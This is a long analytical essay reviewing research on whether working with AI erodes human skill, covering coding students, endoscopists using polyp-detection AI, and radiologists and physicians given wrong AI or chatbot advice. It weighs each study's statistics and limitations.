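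Dhanorkar and colleagues work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the 17 developers they interviewed. All 17 were keen users of agents and mostly gave them small tasks. Interviews can show which shortcuts people take but not how many errors get through as a result. Some of these shortcuts may be reasonable for a prototype that nobody will rely on.

### Longer than one session

The evidence from periods longer than an hour is less alarming. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of people learning to program, with 1,069 participants. Where the final exam allowed AI, students who had learned with it did much better than those who had not. Where the exam barred AI, the average difference was close to zero, at −0.06 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.36 to 0.24.

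The range rules out an average loss as large as the 0.74 in the Trio trial, but both results would fit a true loss of about 0.2 to 0.35. The results may also differ because a student who let AI do the coursework has lectures and weeks of revision in which to catch up before the test, while a programmer who picks up a new library to meet a deadline usually moves on to the next job. The Trio trial is probably the better guide to the programmer's situation. Only three of the ten studies lasted longer than ten weeks, and none of this research measured how well people review code after years of learning with AI.

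In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, over a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for likely signs of it: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick rounds of debugging. Among ordinary users, a one standard deviation increase in these signs was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, roughly 6 percent of their average gain.

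The association was reversed among recent entrants who reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, which bans AI and supervises competitors in person. Those whose practice had shifted more towards the AI-like pattern tended to be on higher-scoring teams, though that result was borderline. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, filter out people who let it do their practice for them. But programmers who improve without AI also solve more problems at the first attempt, which could explain the finalists' result.

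### Experienced developers without AI

All of this evidence concerns people who are learning something. Tom Smykowski, a software writer quoted by InfoQ (2026), objected that the Trio trial shows only how AI affects "learning things that are new to you". He is right, so the trial is evidence of never-skilling rather than deskilling. It still matters for experienced programmers, because they have to learn new libraries throughout their careers. But someone who has written payment code for fifteen years may retain that knowledge much longer than a newcomer retains what they learned about Trio in an hour.

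No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured how many faults experienced developers can still find without AI after using it for months or years. Maier and colleagues list deskilling among experienced developers as a subject for future research. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) follows professional engineers over time, but it records how they perceive their work and productivity, not what they can do unaided.

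Developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they stepped through code with a debugger less, read less documentation, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they rated finding and fixing bugs about the same with and without AI. One developer interviewed for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) said they sometimes submitted AI-written code without adequate review, and that "my level of human thinking has dropped a lot". Such reports make deskilling plausible, but people are poor judges of their own abilities. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), 16 experienced developers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

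The closest experiment on experienced professionals comes from law. Yao recounts that Autor and colleagues gave practising patent lawyers AI for three months, then set them a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed the control group. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but their scores were more often either poor or good, which suggests that some learned from the AI while others relied on it to do the work. If programming is similar, an expert's skill might survive months of AI use or even improve. However, three months is short for skills built over decades, and drafting a document is a different task from finding someone else's mistake.

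A proper test of deskilling among programmers would resemble the trial by Becker and colleagues, which randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each task. That trial measured only speed, but researchers could have the same developers review code without AI every year and see whether they caught a smaller share of the errors. Recruitment is becoming difficult, however. When METR (2026), the organisation behind the 2025 trial, began a new one, many more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who refuse may well include the developers who depend on AI most, so a study of volunteers could miss much of the deskilling.

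## Colonoscopy doctors tested without AI after using it

Colonoscopy studies have come closer than programming studies to measuring what experienced people can still do without AI after working with it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist pushes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube back.

Endoscopists mainly look for adenomas, harmless growths that can turn into cancer, and usually remove them on the spot. A single colonoscopy misses about 26 percent of adenomas, according to *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025). Some missed adenomas sit behind a fold and never appear on the screen, while others appear but the doctor does not recognise them.

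AI can help doctors spot the growths that appear in the video. It analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, the general name for such growths. The doctor judges whether each box is right and still has to spot any polyps the AI misses.

The standard measure of an endoscopist's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Unlike a checker's detection rate, which is the share of real errors caught, this rate can't show what share of patients with adenomas the doctor identified, because nobody knows how many patients had them. The rate falls if doctors get worse at finding adenomas or if fewer of their patients have any.

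### Four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the AI came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years of experience. The study compared roughly three months before the AI arrived with three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the AI.

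| Period | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

After the doctors had used AI, the rate at which they found adenomas without it fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31 percent (odds ratio 0.69, range 0.53 to 0.89). The odds are the number of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma divided by the number in whom they did not. The rate fell at all four centres. Omer Ahmad of University College London, in a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, called this "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

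Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had found without it a few months earlier, although that difference could be chance. This result is odd because trials usually favour AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 trials in which the average detection rate was 44.7 percent with AI and 36.7 percent without.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because using it had already made the doctors worse at the unaided procedures used for comparison. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI. A simpler explanation for the Polish figures is that something unrelated to AI may have lowered the rate on all days in the second period, and AI may have partly offset the drop.

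### Whether the patients changed

On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for most of the year. The four centres used the freed capacity to see more people from the waiting list for diagnostic colonoscopies, the only kind in the study, and the number of these rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the extra work might have left doctors tired or short of time. But the 795 excludes the screening colonoscopies that the centres were still doing in 2021, so their total workload may have grown much less. A change in the kind of patient is a more serious concern, because people from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas than earlier patients.

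The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, but it was also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and younger patients have fewer. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were at least 60, but the reason for the examination was unknown in 37 percent of cases. Zhou thinks unmeasured differences probably remain, and points out that the paper doesn't explain in detail how patients were selected for the comparison.

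The number of procedures from each centre adds to that doubt. The four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 procedures in the first period, and between 110 and 192 each without AI in the second. The nearly equal counts in the first period look as if each centre supplied a set number of cases, about 200, although the paper describes the sample as all eligible diagnostic colonoscopies.

The five women among the 19 endoscopists accounted for about two-thirds of the drop. Their rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's went from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change small enough to be chance. Rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues say that the centres' pattern could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency for ordinary results to follow unusually good ones. Regression to the mean may also explain the women's results, but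 it would explain the whole drop only if the
 whole group's starting rate, measured in autumn, had been unusually high by chance.

In the same study, the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the change was not statistically significant. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal and more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) find these results hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

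The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by 20 percent, almost the same proportion as the adenoma detection rate, so the two results are consistent. But the number varies so much between patients that a study of this size can't rule out chance as the cause of the fall. The result for advanced adenomas is better evidence against a serious loss of skill, since it suggests that any extra adenomas the doctors missed were mostly small. Even so, the doctors found only about 90 advanced adenomas across the two periods, too few to rule out a fall of nearly half.

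In a December 2025 reply to several letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for clinical studies "to determine whether this effect is genuine". One of the letters, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), was also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning by Sánchez (2026), also treats the result as an early signal. Press coverage has been bolder. Scientific American presented the study as showing "how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities", though it also quoted Mori as saying that more studies were needed.

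### Norwegian doctors before, during and after AI

Mori also worked on a larger study that found no such drop, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, aiming for at least 100 procedures in each phase. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

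Pedersen and colleagues measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Norway's national register uses this measure because it is available immediately, without waiting for a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma. Doctors estimate the polyp's size by comparing it with an instrument, and their judgements differ. The measure includes sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can become cancer and that the Polish study left out. But it excludes the smallest polyps, which AI is most useful for finding and which may make up much of what the Polish doctors missed.

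| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after versus before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The AI clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their detection rate of 36.3 percent afterwards mostly reflects which doctors did the procedures, rather than a lasting gain. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase, and doctors who had found more polyps from the start did most of the rest. If every doctor had kept their first-phase rate, the group's rate would still have been 35.8 percent. The odds ratio accounts for differences between doctors, which is why it is so close to 1.

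These doctors also gained about 17 months of experience between the first phase and the last. Some would presumably have improved in that time anyway, which could hide a loss caused by the AI.

Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps more often after the AI phase than before it, and three less often. Their rate had not risen while they were using the AI, either. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some experienced doctors may have been unenthusiastic about the tool, and report that some found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who take little notice of the AI's boxes are unlikely to become dependent on them, so this result may not apply to doctors who rely on AI heavily.

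### Three years in a Japanese hospital

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) describes a third study, which ran at a hospital in Yokohama from January 2021 to December 2023. The researchers installed AI in half of the endoscopy rooms, so the doctors carried out procedures both with and without it throughout. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to the same number of similar patients examined without it. Fifty-three endoscopists took part, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

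Okumura and colleagues split the doctors into two groups at an adenoma detection rate of 25 percent, measured before the AI arrived. They tracked each group's procedures without AI using a running score that shows whether results are getting better or worse against a set standard. The doctors with higher starting rates improved over the three years, and the others showed no significant change. In a conference summary of the same study, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025) reported that the adenoma detection rate over the whole period was 40.5 percent with AI and 32.4 percent without it.

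*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in *Endoscopy*, the journal that published the study, calls the result reassuring. It also notes that the study covered a single hospital, did not include beginners and had developers of the AI system on its team. It contrasts the result with a drop in Poland "especially among less experienced endoscopists", but all 19 of the Polish doctors were experienced.

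Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors in the Japanese data had found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suggested that the AI's boxes might draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, a doctor's adenoma detection rate could rise while the examination became less useful.

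The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that there were only 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across. Doctors would hardly need AI to see a growth that large, so the team thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in a way the matching had missed. This is plausible, but it weakens the comparison between AI-assisted and unaided procedures, because groups that differed in cancers may also have differed in adenomas. The finding that unaided performance did not decline is less affected because it follows unaided procedures over time. It would still be wrong if the patients changed over the three years, or if the doctors' growing experience made up for a loss of skill.

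### New endoscopists who trained with AI

In a separate Polish study, Orzeszko and colleagues looked for never-skilling by comparing three newly trained endoscopists who had trained with AI to three who had trained without it. All six had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies in training, and the researchers examined the first 1,000 that each did without AI after training.

The doctors who had trained with AI had a higher adenoma detection rate than the others (35.5 versus 30.3 percent) and found sessile serrated lesions in more patients (12.5 versus 7.1 percent). They also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, though more than a third of the inspection times were missing. Orzeszko and colleagues think the doctors may have learned to look more carefully because of frequent alerts during training.

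The average programmer who learned Trio with an assistant had the opposite result. The boxes may work more like an instructor pointing at the screen than a chatbot writing the answer, because the trainee still has to steer the camera, look at the marked spot and decide what it is. But with three doctors in each group, one unusually careful person could account for much of the difference. Having 6,000 patients makes the estimate of each doctor's rate more precise, but does not establish whether the two groups would have differed anyway.

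### What the three main studies allow one to conclude

| Study | Doctors | AI use at the time of the unaided test | Measure | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | On some dates, off on others | At least one adenoma | Fell within about three months |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced | AI removed | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | No significant change |
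| Okumura and colleagues | 53, no beginners | In half of the rooms | Adenoma detection rate over time | No decline in three years |

The Norwegian study does not refute the Polish one. For experienced doctors, the plausible range for the odds ratio is 0.53 to 0.89 in Poland and 0.76 to 1.12 in Norway, so a moderate loss, with an odds ratio between 0.76 and 0.89, would fit both studies. For a doctor who starts at 28 percent, that would mean a drop of about two to five percentage points. The difference between the central estimates, 0.69 in Poland and 0.93 in Norway, could be due to chance.

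The Norwegian study found no significant change, but its data would fit a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent or a rise to almost 31 percent, so the doctors may have lost some skill. The data make a loss as large as the Polish study's central estimate unlikely, at least for polyps of 5 millimetres or more and for doctors who have stopped using AI.

The overlap doesn't prove that a moderate loss occurred, either. The Norwegian range also includes no change, and the Polish range reflects only chance variation. If the patients from the waiting list had fewer adenomas, correcting for that would shift the whole Polish range towards 1.

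Pedersen and colleagues suggest how both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up, so the effect may fade after doctors stop using AI. A drop that lasted only a few weeks might not show up in the Norwegian averages, which cover several months. But the Japanese doctors' unaided results did not decline, even though they were also still using AI at other times. Continued use cannot be the whole explanation unless something else about the Japanese hospital protected its doctors.

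Together, the studies suggest that a large, lasting loss of skill is unlikely over the periods they cover. A smaller or temporary loss remains possible. To settle the question, researchers could randomly assign some endoscopists to use AI and others to work without it, then test both groups unaided on similar patients. The group without AI would show how much the rate changes for reasons unrelated to AI.

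### Lost skill or less effort

Even if the Polish drop was real and AI caused it, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Deskilling happens through lack of practice, and these doctors still did 47 percent of their diagnostic colonoscopies (648 of 1,382) without AI in the second period. The research on skill decay that Arthur and colleagues reviewed concerned people who had stopped doing a task altogether. Osmani also doubted that doctors so experienced could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

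Budzyń and colleagues propose an explanation closer to reduced effort. They think people who get used to AI support may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it. An endoscopist who expects the AI to draw a box around each polyp may search the screen less actively, and may keep doing so when working without the AI.

There is some evidence for such a habit. In an experiment that several of these researchers cite, endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was marking polyps. Levartovsky and Kopylov, two Israeli gastroenterologists who also wrote to the journal about the Polish study, concluded that doctors using AI wait for its cues instead of searching systematically. But the experiment recorded what doctors did while the AI was on, so it doesn't show that they search any less once it is off.

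Van de Sande and colleagues describe a less discouraging possibility, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor who leaves some of the spotting of growths to the AI might give more attention to exposing the whole lining of the bowel or judging which growths matter. This could be a good use of the doctor's time while the AI is working, but hospitals would still need to preserve doctors' ability to manage without it. The researchers recommend regular practice with the AI switched off.

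Budzyń and colleagues did not have data on withdrawal times, meaning how long an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. These would have helped to tell these explanations apart. If the doctors had hurried on days without AI, reduced effort would be the likely cause. If they had taken as long as before and still found fewer adenomas, they might have been paying less attention or recognising less of what they saw. Zhou adds that a change in withdrawal time alone could have greatly affected the detection rate.

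A better test would use recorded colonoscopies in which experts have already identified every visible polyp. Endoscopists could watch them without AI before they start using it and again every few months, knowing that someone will score them. A doctor who does well on the recordings but finds fewer adenomas in the clinic has probably kept the skill and is using it less. If a doctor's score falls while the scores of colleagues who don't use AI hold steady, the doctor has probably lost some skill. The recordings could include polyps that the AI is known to miss, because doctors have to catch those when checking its work. None of the three main studies measured how often they do.

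## Doctors given wrong advice by AI

Hospitals depend most on a human check when the AI is switched on and makes a mistake. The colonoscopy studies did not test this, but researchers have tested it with mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. In these experiments, radiologists are given advice that is sometimes wrong while they read images whose correct interpretation the researchers already know.

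### Wrong grades on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A computer suggested a grade for each image. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

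| Radiologists | Number | Correct grades when the advice was right | Correct grades when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's advice was right, the three groups of radiologists scored within three points of each other. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to the RSNA press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When the advice was wrong, this group did more than twice as well as the beginners but still misgraded more than half of those mammograms.

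The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because nobody read the mammograms without advice. Right suggestions presumably raised the scores and wrong ones lowered them, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. If the beginners would have graded 60 percent correctly by themselves, then wrong advice lowered their score by 40 points and right advice raised it by 20.

Sánchez notes that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Radiologists might be more careful at work. But the frequent errors could also have made them more suspicious than they would be of a product that makes one mistake a month. The experiment measured deference rather than loss of skill, because reading 50 images with a new system is too little exposure for radiologists to lose their ability to read mammograms.

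### Cancers the AI did not mark

A screening tool can also mislead a reader by marking nothing. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied this with a commercial product and ten screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with the AI's marks on the screen. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy cases that it had marked.

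Median sensitivity, the share of cancers a reader catches, was 71 percent for the 14 missed cancers when the readers worked without AI and 39 percent when they worked with it. This study included the unaided test that Dratsch and colleagues left out. The readers had been able to find most of these cancers only six weeks earlier, which shows that they still had the skill but used it less well with the AI on.

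Eye tracking showed that readers paused slightly less often on these images, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. In Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), Taib and colleagues attribute the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". But a 6 percent drop in pauses seems small compared with a drop of nearly half in the detection rate. Some readers may have looked at the right spot and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

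The same readers did better with AI on the healthy cases it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39 percent of them compared with 21 percent unaided. Perhaps experienced readers are good at dismissing false marks. Or these readers may have become less inclined to call anyone back in the second round, which would lower both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Everyone read without AI first, so such a shift could come from the AI or from seeing the images again.

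*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes another experiment that found a similar shift, this time across a whole test set. Radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them with cancer, with and without an AI calibrated for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. With two readers per image and a discussion of disagreements, they caught 81 percent of the cancers without AI and 75 percent with it. They correctly cleared 67 percent of the healthy cases without AI and 86 percent with it. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had caught without it, and caught 16 they had missed without it.

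A narrower search can help if the AI marks the right place. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately than without it.

### When the AI is rarely wrong

These test sets contained far more AI errors than a hospital would normally see. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial with a more realistic error rate, in which pathologists diagnosed lung disease with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or about 2 percent. The pathologists' diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of these, but in 81 of the 93 they had also been wrong without AI. The other 12 diagnoses had changed from right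 to wrong. Across the trial, the AI improved more diagnoses than it made worse.

Twelve in more than 5,000 is a small risk to patients, mainly because the AI was seldom wrong, but it is a poor measure of how well the pathologists checked the AI. They could hardly be expected to catch its mistakes when they didn't know the right answer themselves. They had been right without AI in at most 39 of the 120 readings (120 minus 81), so when the AI contradicted a correct diagnosis, they abandoned it at least 31 percent of the time (12 of 39).

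Evidence from routine work is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows 389 radiologists at a large hospital system who looked for blood clots in the lungs on 117,063 scans. They agreed with the AI on 97 percent of the scans it judged clear and 84 percent of those in which it reported a clot. In the first year they rejected 30 percent of the clots it reported, and disagreement then fell sharply. This could be because they learned that the AI was usually right or because they stopped checking it so closely, and agreement rates can't distinguish between the two.

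According to Hall, the Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser warned in an editorial on the eye-tracking study that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

### One human reader instead of two

Wrong advice matters more when fewer people look at each image. In Sweden and Britain, two people normally read each screening mammogram, and health services hope to save time by giving AI part of that work.

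Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram for risk, and about 90 percent of the mammograms went to one person instead of two, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That averages 1.1 human readings per woman instead of 2, a 45 percent cut, close to the 44 percent the trial measured.

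According to Sánchez's summary of the results, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and include some that readers missed, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76). So a screening programme can find more cancer with AI even if readers are worse at catching the cancers the AI misses.

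A cancer that the AI scores as low risk now has one human reader instead of two. If two readers each had a 71 percent chance of spotting such a cancer unaided, as in Taib and colleagues' test, and their mistakes were unrelated, at least one of them would spot it about 92 percent of the time. A single reader influenced by the AI as strongly as those in the test would spot it 39 percent of the time. The true difference would be smaller because real readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers. In MASAI, the gains elsewhere outweighed any loss of this kind.

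Readers also get less practice. If ten radiologists screen 50,000 women a year and two of them read each mammogram, each radiologist reads 10,000. The Swedish arrangement needs only 55,000 readings for the same women, or 5,500 per radiologist if they share the work equally. Each still reads about as many high-risk images as before, because those continue to go to two people, but only half as many low-risk ones (4,500 instead of 9,000). The low-risk images are where they would practise finding a faint cancer in an image that looks normal, which is the skill they need when the AI misses one. The hospital could instead have five or six people read about 10,000 each. They would keep most of their practice, but fewer radiologists would have the skill.

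MASAI could not measure the long-term effect of this change because its readers had presumably learned their job under double reading. Like the first operators of automated plants in Bainbridge's account, they still had skills from the older way of working.

Britain's EDITH trial, which Yesil (2026) describes in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, is enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites to find out whether software can replace the second person who reads each mammogram. An earlier NHS study of Google's system, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated this replacement and estimated that it would reduce reading time by 32 percent and find 17.7 percent more cancers. Reading time would fall by less than half, presumably because people would still have to settle disagreements between the AI and the first reader.

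In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

Tools that succeed in trials may not succeed in routine use. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recalls that US clinics widely adopted an earlier generation of computer-aided detection for mammograms. Later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the assumed benefit. Pesapane thinks the way radiologists read alongside the software was partly to blame.

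### Reading without AI after two years with it

Very few studies have tested whether radiologists become worse at reading scans alone after using AI for a long time. *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. Three senior radiologists had reported on 980 chest scans before they began using AI to find lung nodules, small spots that are occasionally early cancers. After about 26 months of routine AI use, they stopped using it and reread the scans they had reported on. They read them again after working without AI for three months.

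The radiologists had originally reported a nodule in 37.8 percent of the scans. That figure fell to 26.5 percent at the first rereading and rose to 43.2 percent at the second. Most of the change involved nodules of 5 millimetres or less.

A temporary loss of skill would explain the fall and the recovery, and would fit Pedersen and colleagues' suggestion that any effect on colonoscopy doctors fades once they stop using AI. But the original readings were reports on current patients, while the rereadings were a research exercise using only the images, so the radiologists may have put less effort into the rereadings. By the last round they were also seeing the same scans for the third time.

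No one established which nodules were real, so the rise to 43.2 percent could mean that the radiologists found more nodules or raised more false alarms. If they had only recovered a lost skill, the rate should have returned to about 37.8 percent, not risen well above it. The study also had no comparison group that had never used AI.

### Wrong answers from chatbots

A chatbot's diagnosis is harder to check than a mark AI makes on an image. A radiologist can look again at the marked spot, but Sánchez points out that checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

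*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

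Physicians who received the planted errors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the others. Only half of their cases contained errors, so if the sound cases were unaffected, the gap on the faulty ones was about 28 points. As in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, nobody worked without AI advice, so the gap includes whatever the other group gained from good recommendations. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped even though it did not prevent the errors.

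Researchers can measure the harm more directly if doctors answer before they see the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then read an answer from CORA, a chatbot that cites medical sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

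The researchers did not plant CORA's errors. In 48 cases, CORA gave a wrong answer to a physician who had started with the right one, and the physician abandoned the right answer in 17 of them, or about 35 percent. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the cited sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source did.

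This result is discouraging because hospitals might expect citations to make a chatbot easier to check. But it doesn't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and those who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see support for a different one.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which wrong AI answers with convincing explanations lowered laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21 percent, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Wrong advice may also mislead doctors when it comes from a human. Sánchez cites an experiment in which identical wrong advice impaired physicians about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

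Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried warning doctors about particular answers. They gave 72 physicians trained to use AI recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's score on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models. This raised their scores by 7.6 points compared with the rest, but it meant relying on more AI to identify doubtful answers.

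### Trainees who learn with AI

Doctors in training have less knowledge to help them challenge a confident wrong answer. For *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations were no more helpful than no explanation. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), the students with the weakest initial answers gained most from AI, but students did not seem able to tell reliably whether the AI was improving their answers or making them worse.

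The never-skilling argument is that years of such use may keep trainees from learning to interpret scans themselves. A radiology resident, a doctor training in the specialty, learns partly by committing to an interpretation and then hearing from a senior colleague what was wrong with it. If the AI suggests an interpretation first, the resident may never have to commit to one, and because the report is usually good, the senior colleague finds little to correct. Some years later, the resident becomes the senior colleague responsible for catching the AI's mistakes.

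Cottingham (2026), in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, describes three ways that Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School and his team think this could happen. Trainees may not develop clinical reasoning because the AI supplies the answers. They may not learn when to trust the AI and when to check its answers. They may also become worse at monitoring their own reasoning, and so fail to notice when they are unsure.

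An experienced doctor can compare AI's answers with what she learned before she had it. The physician Rachael Bedard wrote in *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026) that she uses AI all the time in her practice but worries about what it means for her students and residents.

Nobody has yet shown that AI causes never-skilling in doctors. In *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, Monnerat summarizes the article in which Liu's team set out the idea, and calls it "a risk model and research agenda, not a proven phenomenon". Dratsch and colleagues' results are consistent with it, because radiologists with very different amounts of experience performed similarly until the advice was wrong. But the experiment compared different people at one time, and its five very experienced radiologists had built up their skill before modern AI, so it doesn't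 show how well someone who trains with AI will read images after 15 years.

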